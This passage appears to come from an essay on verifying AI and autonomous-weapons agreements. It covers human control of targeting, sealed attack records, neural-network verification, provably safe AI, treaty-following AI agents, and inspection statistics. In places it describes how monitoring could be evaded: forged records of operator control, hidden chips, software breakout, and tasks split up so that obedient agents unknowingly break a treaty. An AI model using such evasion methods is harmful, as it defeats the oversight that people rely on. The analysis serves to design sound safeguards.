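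Even a weapon that meets every condition may be under human control only in name. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour. Each approval could satisfy the criterion, even though about 18 of the targets would be mistakes at that error rate.

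Measuring how often operators reject the targets a machine proposes is more useful than setting a minimum time for each decision, because an officer can let a minute pass without thinking. Airports test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags, and an army could similarly add false targets to its exercises. An operator who approves 18 out of 20 false targets is deferring to the machine. The results would show how that operator behaves in an exercise, where they may be more careful than under fire.

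The condition about the screen is also weaker than it looks. A red box labelled "tank, 97 percent" could meet it, but the operator would see only the machine's conclusion and none of the evidence for it. Good evidence does not guarantee a good decision either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The captain had the authority to fire and gave the order after members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them. The ship's own records later showed that it had been climbing, so the correct altitude was available on board.

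### Sealing the record of each attack

An inspector who examines a drone in its hangar learns little about who will control it, because the owner can change the software the next day. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead, in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants to ban autonomous weapons.

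Under one proposed scheme, the military would record what the operator saw and did during each engagement. It would keep the records and promptly send a hash of each one to an international organisation set up by the treaty. Later, the organisation would pick some engagements, check the records against their hashes and see whether a person had been in control.

The formula for sampling plutonium cans also applies here. If an army reports 1,000 engagements and 20 of them had no human operator, checking 100 records at random gives about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the record of an autonomous attack looks different from the others.

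There are several objections, and some have better answers than others.

**Secrecy.** The recordings would show an enemy how good the sensors are and how the army chooses targets. The scheme deals with much of this, because the organisation opens only a few of the records and could wait to open them until the information is out of date. But the number of hashes would still show how many attacks an army was making each day. An army could hide that by sending a fixed number of hashes daily, including some for empty records, though the organisation would then have to open more records.

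An army might send no hash for an autonomous attack. If others could prove from wreckage or witnesses that the attack took place, the missing hash would be evidence of a breach. The army's risk of being caught is small for an attack at sea or on a target with no survivors.

**Forgery.** An army could let a drone attack by itself and then film an officer pretending to control it. In 2013 it would have been hard to fake the video, the sensor data and the operator's commands in the few minutes before the hash was due. Software that generates video has made this much easier. The console and the weapon would now each need a tamper-resistant device that signs the data as it is recorded, which brings back all the difficulties of trusting equipment that the host controls.

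**Breakout.** The records describe past attacks. Nothing in the scheme prevents a state from keeping them perfectly for ten years and then loading autonomous software on the first day of a major war. The scheme's supporters can reply only that an army trained and equipped around human operators would find it harder to change quickly, and that argument is weaker if the change requires only a software update.

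No treaty has adopted the scheme, but for ordinary operations it would give better evidence than either of the November decisions provides for. It would not show whether the operator's decision was good, but someone who opened the record could see, for example, that the decision took only three seconds.

### What a verifier can prove about a neural network

Gubrud and Altmann's records concern the operator. A treaty might also limit the model, for example by requiring that a target-recognition program never mistake an ambulance for a tank. Programs called neural-network verifiers can prove statements about what a network will do, typically that every input within certain bounds produces an output within certain bounds.

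Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = a − b

Suppose the requirement is that y is never negative. A quick method is to track the range of each number separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so a does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. That puts y between −1 and 2, which does not prove the requirement. The lower bound of −1 comes from combining a = 0 with b = 1, which no input produces.

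The verifier can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then b is x₁ − x₂ and y is 2x₂. If x₁ is smaller, then b is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂. Neither value of y can be negative, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Each unit that takes a maximum can double the number of cases to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied a verifier called Reluplex to experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 such units, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided splitting most of the units into cases. It proved several requirements and found inputs that violated others. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

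Later verifiers use better bounds and split less often. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025 and can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. Verifiers usually try to prove that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. Proofs about transformers, the kind of network behind language models, have been on a smaller scale. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers whose only task was to find the largest number in a short list.

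These networks are tiny beside a language model with 405 billion weights, but stating the requirement may be a bigger obstacle than size. Even a verifier that could handle a model of any size would need a requirement stated in terms of the network's numbers, such as "the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1 percent." The requirement "the answer is 'tank' only if the picture shows a tank" can't be stated that way, because nobody can define a tank as a set of pixel values. A network that calls every ambulance a tank would still meet the first requirement if it gave the same answer when the pixels changed slightly.

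A language model's possible inputs are easy to define. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, a huge but finite set. The set of forbidden outputs is harder to define, because it would have to include every text that helps someone make a biological weapon but exclude the textbooks that help a doctor treat the disease.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

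Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, think that proofs can nevertheless be the basis of AI safety. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argued that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much more capable than people, because even an AI that might outwit any human guard cannot do what is mathematically impossible. The AI could find the proofs itself, since a simple proof checker would reject any that were wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it obeys the rules. They hope that AI tools can extract the useful things a neural network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

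*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

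A reservoir makes a simple invented example. Let hₜ be the water level on day t in metres, iₜ the rise caused by that day's inflow and oₜ the fall caused by the water released:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + iₜ − oₜ

The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. Suppose the daily inflow in the world model is at most 0.5 metres. An AI chooses how much water to release, and a small checking program overrules any choice that would leave hₜ − oₜ above 9.5 metres. If the level starts at or below 10 metres and the gates can always lower it by half a metre a day, the next day's level is at most 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 metres, and the same argument holds for every day after that. The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses, so it holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands.

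Then a storm brings 0.8 metres in a day. The proof is still valid, but the water goes over the dam.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general objection that proofs are about symbols, and the physical world matches those symbols only roughly. Engineers can model a reservoir well enough, but Dickson argues that the dangers people fear most from AI are far too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need to model what it does inside human bodies, measure the starting conditions accurately, and keep inspecting the real system to check that it still matched the model.

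One reply is that a world model does not have to be accurate if it is cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues allow models that leave some things undetermined. The verifier would then have to show that

P(harm) ≤ ε in every world that the model permits

where ε is the largest acceptable risk. The reservoir's engineers could assume an inflow of 2 metres instead of 0.5. This answers the objection where people know what to be cautious about, and the price is lost usefulness, since the reservoir would have to stay emptier all year. It is much less convincing for an AI that talks to millions of people. A model cautious enough to include every way in which a conversation might lead to harm would probably forbid all conversation.

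Supporters can also put a provable check where the AI has to act on the world, instead of trying to prove that the AI itself is harmless. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could reject any order that matches a list of dangerous sequences. Engineers can specify that check exactly and prove that the machine carries it out. But the check would miss a dangerous sequence that no one has seen before. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the same weakness, which is why the convention also needed a general ban based on purpose to cover chemicals that nobody had thought to list.

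Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much more powerful in time to help. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries are strong evidence against that doubt for proofs about software. They make Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for hardware and code considerably more realistic than it was when Dickson wrote, but they help less with the full programme of Dalrymple and colleagues. The theorems Claude proved had short, exact statements, such as that a program never crashes, and nobody has written a comparable statement for "this model will not help to start an epidemic".

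### Agents that obey a treaty

A different approach is to have the AI read the rules in ordinary language. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the research institute LawAI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The treaty might forbid agents to attack critical infrastructure, support a coup or communicate in hidden codes. States could use such agents to bind themselves to the treaty, because the agents would refuse orders to break it.

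This could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because rivals have less need to monitor a state's orders if its agents reliably refuse forbidden ones. It also builds on existing practice, since AI companies already train models to follow written principles. Scale AI has advertised a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that include the norms of international humanitarian law.

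A rival could verify only part of the commitment that *Treaty-Following AI* calls "verifiable". Cryptographic proofs can show which model is answering, and inspectors can test that model beforehand, but neither shows that it will refuse a forbidden order worded in a way that nobody tested. A government could also deceive its own agents. It might tell one that a hospital's network belongs to an army, or divide an attack into 20 tasks that look harmless separately and give each to a different agent. A perfectly obedient agent would then help to break the treaty without knowing it. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, which build most of the advanced models.

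It might seem safer to translate the treaty into logic, so that a program could apply it and engineers could prove that the program did so correctly. Lawyers and computer scientists have tried this with national law. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London published a version of the British Nationality Act as a computer program. Much of the Act went into logic easily, because it consists of conditions about births, dates and parents. Other parts were harder:

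- A newborn found abandoned in Britain counts as the child of a citizen "unless the contrary is shown". In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, but here it has to, because someone may later find the parents.
- Some conditions, such as being of good character, have no definition that a program can apply. A person has to supply the answer.

Treaties are also hard to formalise because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to be interpreted in good faith, giving their words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A formula applies only as written. For example, a treaty might forbid an agent to cause "serious damage to critical infrastructure", and a formal version might list 400 networks and define serious damage as an outage of more than six hours. An agent could then shut down all 400 for five hours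 without violating this version. A judge would probably call that a breach of the treaty, and would probably say the same of an attack on a kind of infrastructure that did not exist when the negotiators made the list.

When a treaty has official texts in two languages, both normally have equal authority. A formal version would be a third text, and the parties would have to decide whether it prevails when it differs from the others. They might reasonably let it prevail on matters like dates, thresholds and signatures, but not on the meaning of words like "serious".

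An agent that reads a treaty's ordinary text keeps more of the meaning, but two agents may read it differently, and nobody can prove how either will read it in a new situation. *Treaty-Following AI* considers giving such treaties their own rules of interpretation and courts. A court could correct an agent's reading after a dispute, which is how states already handle disagreements about treaties. But an agent might act on a bad reading thousands of times before any court heard the case.

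### Promising a process or a result

Negotiators can get around some of these problems by choosing what to promise. A state cannot prove that its models are safe, but it can promise to serve only models on an agreed register and to register only those that have passed agreed tests. Each of these is a fact about what somebody did with a particular file:

| Claim | What can be established |
|---|---|
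| These answers came from the registered model | Provable for a sample of the answers |
| The registered model got these scores on the agreed tests | Provable, if both sides trust the test or check a proof of it |
| The weapon's program fires only after a signed command | Provable for the program, but not for a weapon that someone has altered |
| The operator understood what was on the screen | Not provable, though exercises give some evidence |
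| The model cannot help to make a biological weapon | Not provable by tests, which can only show that it can |
| The model will cause no serious harm | Not provable |

A model can pass a fair test and still fail many times a day in use. Suppose inspectors give a model 10,000 randomly chosen requests and it handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 0.0003. The inspectors can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 such requests. If it receives a million similar requests a day, that still allows up to 300 failures daily. Someone trying to misuse the model will not choose requests at random, so the inspectors can infer very little from this figure about that person's chance of success.

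A promise about process also gives a government an incentive to do only what the process requires. Its laboratories could train models to do well on the agreed tests, and its officers could wait out the minimum time before approving each target. But a government may break a promise about results without meaning to, and its rivals may accuse it of doing so whenever something goes wrong.

Suppose a registered model, tested as agreed and served without alteration, helps a terrorist group release a pathogen in another country. Every proof would still be valid, so if the treaty had promised only a process, the host would have complied and the victims' government would have no complaint under the treaty. But the host would be in breach if it had promised that its models would do no such harm, even though it had done everything an inspector could check. The negotiators would need to decide beforehand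 which promise they meant, because after the attack the two governments would have strong reasons to read the text differently.

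## From evidence to a verdict

Suppose a power sensor in a data centre signals undeclared training, but the network recorder beside it shows nothing unusual. An employee has also told inspectors that several colleagues have left for a project they won't discuss. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and someone has to decide how strongly the findings together point to a violation.

### How much an alarm proves

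The chance that a host is cheating after an alarm depends on three numbers. Write p for the probability that it was cheating before anyone ran the test, d for the detection probability and a for the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(cheating, given an alarm) = d × p / (d × p + a × (1 − p))

Suppose the test detects 95 percent of violations, the false alarm rate is 5 percent and the prior chance of cheating is 1 percent. Out of 10,000 such hosts, 100 cheat and 95 of those set off the alarm, as do 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are genuine. With a prior of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an alarm means a 91 percent chance of cheating.

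If nobody knows more than that the prior is between 1 and 10 percent and the false alarm rate between 1 and 5 percent, these are the possible results:

| What the tests showed | Lowest chance of cheating | Highest chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm | 16% | 91% |
| No alarm | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Alarms from two independent tests | 78% | 99.9% |
| An alarm from one test, none from another | 1% | 35% |

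After a single alarm, the chance that a rival has violated the agreement might be only one in six, or it might be close to certain. A government should therefore run another test that is unlikely to share the first one's errors before it accuses the rival or dismisses the alarm.

Measuring the false alarm rate would also help, and inspectors can do this by running the test on work they know is permitted. If the rate were 1 percent, an alarm would mean at least a 49 percent chance of cheating. The prior is harder to settle, because no experiment shows how often a particular government cheats. Two officials could therefore reason correctly from the same alarm and reach different conclusions. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, an official whose prior was 10 percent would be 91 percent sure of a violation, while one whose prior was 1 percent would think it about as likely as not.

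The reassuring figures for a test that raises no alarm assume that it covers every place where the host might cheat. If half of all violations would happen on hidden chips, the true detection probability is 47.5 percent, and the chance that the host is cheating despite the lack of an alarm is between about 0.5 and 6 percent.

### Leaving the unknown numbers open

Real cases involve many more events than one alarm. Analysts often represent these events in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Analysts normally need data on past cases to fill in the tables, but arms control has few such cases.

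In *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, Beaumont and Huth (2017) leave the unknown entries as variables and constrain the values they can take. A statement "must" hold if it is true for every allowed set of values, and "may" hold if it is true for at least one. In the example above, the chance of cheating after an alarm must be above 15 percent and may be above 90 percent. It need not be above 50 percent, because some allowed values put it lower.

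A solver decides such questions by looking for a counterexample. It can also find the highest possible value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In this case, the chance of cheating can reach 50, 75 and 87.5 percent but not 93.75 percent, so the maximum lies between the last two. Six more checks narrow it to within a tenth of a percentage point of 91.3. Someone could work out this small case by hand, but not a network with dozens of events.

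The distinction between "must" and "may" could be useful in a treaty. The parties could let inspectors ask for more access whenever a violation may be more likely than not, and reserve penalties for cases where it must be more likely than not. They would have to agree on the allowed ranges beforehand. A government that expected to be accused would argue for wide ranges, because fewer statements hold throughout a wider range.

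The rules can also contradict each other, as the assumptions did in one of the SP1 processor proofs, in which case every statement "must" hold. Beaumont and Huth's software checks for this by producing values that satisfy the rules or reporting that none exist.

### The arms-inspection case

Beaumont and Huth tried the method on an imaginary inspection, using a network designed by researchers at AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. A host presents a box and declares that it contains a nuclear weapon. An information barrier shows a green light if it detects plutonium in which the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. The host could cheat by tampering with the barrier, putting a substitute source of plutonium in the box, or doing both.

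The inspector picks one or two barriers from the host's pool and takes others away to check for tampering, much as MacArthur and colleagues propose. The network's four connected parts cover the choice of barriers, the measurement, the laboratory examination and the overall judgement about cheating. Some of the probabilities come from experiments on the barrier that Britain and Norway built. Beaumont and Huth describe others as somewhat arbitrary, so they replaced several with variables to see which conclusions would still hold.

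Beaumont and Huth first considered how the host might cheat, allowing any probabilities for its three options that added up to 1. The chance that the inspector would find tampering was never above 19.7 percent. They calculated this without assuming that the host is cheating, so a host that does tamper may face a higher risk. The chance fell almost to zero when a cheating host relied on a substitute source, because there was then no tampering to find. They therefore recommend a radiation monitor at the entrance to stop anyone carrying such a source in.

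Next they compared examining one barrier in the laboratory with examining five, again leaving open how good the laboratory would be, since nobody knew. Examining five could raise the chance of catching a cheating host's tampering by up to 31 percentage points. Examining one could be better by up to 7 points, but only if the laboratory was at its best with one barrier and at its worst with five. When they assumed that the laboratory was good in both cases, examining five was always better, by between 3 and 14 points. That is a "must" result, and a negotiator could rely on it without knowing exactly how good the laboratory is.

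Beaumont and Huth also asked whether a pool of ten barriers would support the same decisions as a pool of 20. The two pools always agreed if the inspector required at least a 26 percent chance of finding tampering before acting, which led them to suggest that a treaty might specify ten to save money. This result is less helpful than it sounds because 26 percent appears to be the highest chance that either pool can reach, so above it the pools agree only because neither would ever lead the inspector to act.

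The conclusions also depended heavily on the quality of the laboratory. Beaumont and Huth used a measure of sensitivity that ranged from 1.17 to 3.58, where a value below 1 means that small errors in an input hardly matter. Some formulas, at about 25 megabytes of text, were too large for the solver, so Beaumont and Huth had to replace them with close approximations.

An AI agreement could use the same structure, with a pool of network recorders in place of the barriers. Hidden chips would then correspond to the substitute source, because examining more recorders would not reveal them.

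### Six ways to check, and what they can verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts to identify six approaches to checking large-scale AI work, meaning work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They think a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself:

| Approach | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
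|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | The inspector may not trust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements show how much work the chips did, and trusted machines re-run samples | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
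| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other or give something away | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for other countries to check |

Each approach must confirm four things: that the declared work is what the host says it is, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of violations of the first three kinds but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a well-informed violator will build a hidden data centre and face a 30 percent risk of detection.

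Three of the six approaches rely on people, and these approaches could start soonest. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on several models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people who knew of a violation had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. The host would also choose the 20 it trusted most. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, a concern that grows as AI systems do more of the laboratories' programming.

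They suggest two safeguards for whistleblowing. Every relevant employee could meet the inspectors regularly, for the same length of time, so that a long meeting would not identify an informant. Any reward should depend on independent confirmation of the report, or employees could profit from false reports.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rely less on people. They consider staff-based checks too unreliable to support an agreement alone, though useful alongside others. Their preferred design is the one with a neutral data centre that Harack later summarised. Their report, also from July 2025, rates different kinds of agreement:

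| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

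Harack and colleagues based these ratings on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that an agreement may have to cover even secret military uses. These assumptions make the "yes" for data centres more impressive, but it depends on political will and on equipment that still needs development.

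### When several checks share a flaw

If six checks each miss half of all violations and their failures are independent, the chance that all six miss a given violation is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is 50 percent.

Even a small risk of a shared flaw makes it much more likely that every check misses a violation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the host has found a trick that defeats every check, and that the checks otherwise fail independently, with each still missing half of violations overall. The chance that all six miss the violation is then about 11 percent, or about seven times what it would be with full independence. Adding a seventh and eighth check would hardly help, because the trick would defeat them too, keeping the chance of a miss above 10 percent.

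Baker and colleagues call their verification approaches "largely independent", which is plausible for some pairs, such as chip logs and whistleblower reports. Other approaches could fail together. Network taps and analog sensors would both send their data to trusted machines for analysis, so a fault in those machines could disable both. A government with a good counterintelligence service could confine a secret project to a few loyal people, which would weaken whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spying. Violators choose their method after studying the inspectors, so they will look for flaws that the checks share.

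The approaches can also strengthen one another. A host would probably need hardware specialists to defeat a chip's security features, and each specialist would be another possible informant. One researcher told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 people working on hardware security, including graduate students.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the six checks has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the errors are independent, an honest host will set off at least one alarm 26 percent of the time. Requiring two alarms before anyone acts cuts this to about 3 percent, but raises the chance of missing a violation from 1.6 to 11 percent. The parties could use both rules, with one alarm leading to questions and two to an inspection.

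### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also reveal where to attack. A state willing to disarm may therefore still refuse verification. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces against him.

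The severity of the conflict varies. An inspection gives away no secrets if it reveals only whether the host complied, or if rival spies already know whatever else it reveals. It exposes much more if the inspector needs the location of every chip that the host's armed forces use. Harack and colleagues suggest putting such chips in sealed, monitored containers that the military can move to undisclosed locations.

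Daley thinks AI makes the conflict worse, because improving one part of verification can aggravate a problem in another. Suppose an inspector keeps a year of detailed power readings. Today's software can use them to tell whether a chip was training a model, and better software might later work out the model's design from them. The host could insist that the inspector delete the readings after an hour, but then nobody could recheck them when an alarm turned out to be ambiguous. Opponents of the agreement at home could cite the unresolved alarm to demand closer monitoring, which would expose more secrets.

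Equipment that provably reveals only "yes" or "no" can interrupt this cycle, because better software can extract almost nothing more from one word. But after a "no", the inspector has no way to find out what went wrong. Baker and colleagues propose that in a serious investigation the two sides could agree to release more information. A limit of one kilobyte a day would protect a model's weights very well. At that rate, 405 billion weights of two bytes each would take more than two million years to extract. But a few kilobytes might be enough to describe a valuable algorithm.

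Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss these problems together. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 of them (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation and discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. It considers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

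The most practical step proposed is research and development that both countries trust. Engineers from the two sides could build and attack a prototype using public models, so neither would have to expose a secret. Negotiators could then work from measurements of the device's leaks and errors, although they would still have to settle how much each government is willing to reveal.

### The inspection nobody has requested

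The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for handling suspected violations. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Stopping one takes a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

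Since 1997, no member has used this right. One likely reason is that requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a site is illegal, and a 70 percent chance that inspectors would find proof if it is. The inspection then has a 42 percent chance of finding proof, so it is more likely to embarrass the accuser than the host. The accuser may also have to hint at how its spies learned about the site, and the host may demand an inspection in return. The right may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can count those.

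An AI agreement could make asking easier by leaving some requests to a body like Daley's joint secretariat, so that no government would have to accuse another. The parties could also allow each side a few visits a year without justification, although the 1963 talks show how hard it can be to agree on a number.

The inspection rules for chemical weapons would be too slow and too lenient for AI. A host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off its computers, and has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. In a data centre, the inspectors need to examine the computers themselves, and 108 hours is more than enough time to overwrite the computers' memory. An inspection would be useful mainly for comparing the site with records the host had already committed to.

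If inspectors find something, the next problem is who decides what it means. What happened and who was responsible are separate questions that are easy to confuse. For several years, the OPCW's investigators in Syria had a mandate to establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. A separate body, set up with the United Nations, identified those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. The next year, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify those responsible itself. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's membership rights, including its vote.

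Responsibility could be just as hard to establish for AI. An illegal training run might be the work of a customer, the cloud company or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably have been expected to notice. Failing to report would then count against them.

The IAEA mainly refers serious cases to states through the UN Security Council. That route would not work against the United States or China, because each has a veto. The council that Scher and colleagues propose could have the same problem, since both countries would sit on it. If its decisions require both to agree, either country could block a verdict against itself.

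The parties could avoid part of this problem by separating the facts from the response. A technical body would publish the evidence and the range of probabilities it supports, and neither government could veto this. Each government would then decide for itself whether to keep complying. The treaty could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach, so that a host would gain nothing by denying access.

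For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues list five responses in order of severity:

1. Ask the host for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, company or activity more closely.
3. Allow more intrusive methods, which might include reading the host's code.
4. Demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
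5. Impose part of the penalty.

The range for a single alarm, 16 to 91 percent, would justify asking for an explanation and probably investigating more closely. It would be much too wide to justify switching off a data centre that serves millions of people, unless the possible harm was extreme and imminent. A partial penalty addresses a different problem, a host that commits many small violations and keeps each one ambiguous, but it sometimes punishes a host that has done nothing wrong.

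### How much doubt a government can accept

No arms agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending the INF Treaty before Congress in 1988, said that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted by Harack and colleagues). The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, and he thought its overlapping verification procedures were good enough. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification system, partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

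How much assurance is enough therefore depends on what a violator could gain from unmonitored computing. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if a perfect verification system covers 80 percent of its rival's computing. If the rival has 100,000 H100s, the 20,000 left uncovered could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, twice the EU's threshold. That gap might be tolerable if the agreement exists to give warning of the very largest projects, but it would make the system useless for enforcing MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

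Partial assurance is most convincing against violations that take a long time. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of noticing a secret project each month, independent of other months, they have a 93 percent chance of noticing it within a year. A training run that finishes in three weeks would face only one such check and have an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed. Governments can also respond to what they learn and comply again if the other side does, and Harack and colleagues argue that frequent checks make this kind of cooperation easier to sustain.
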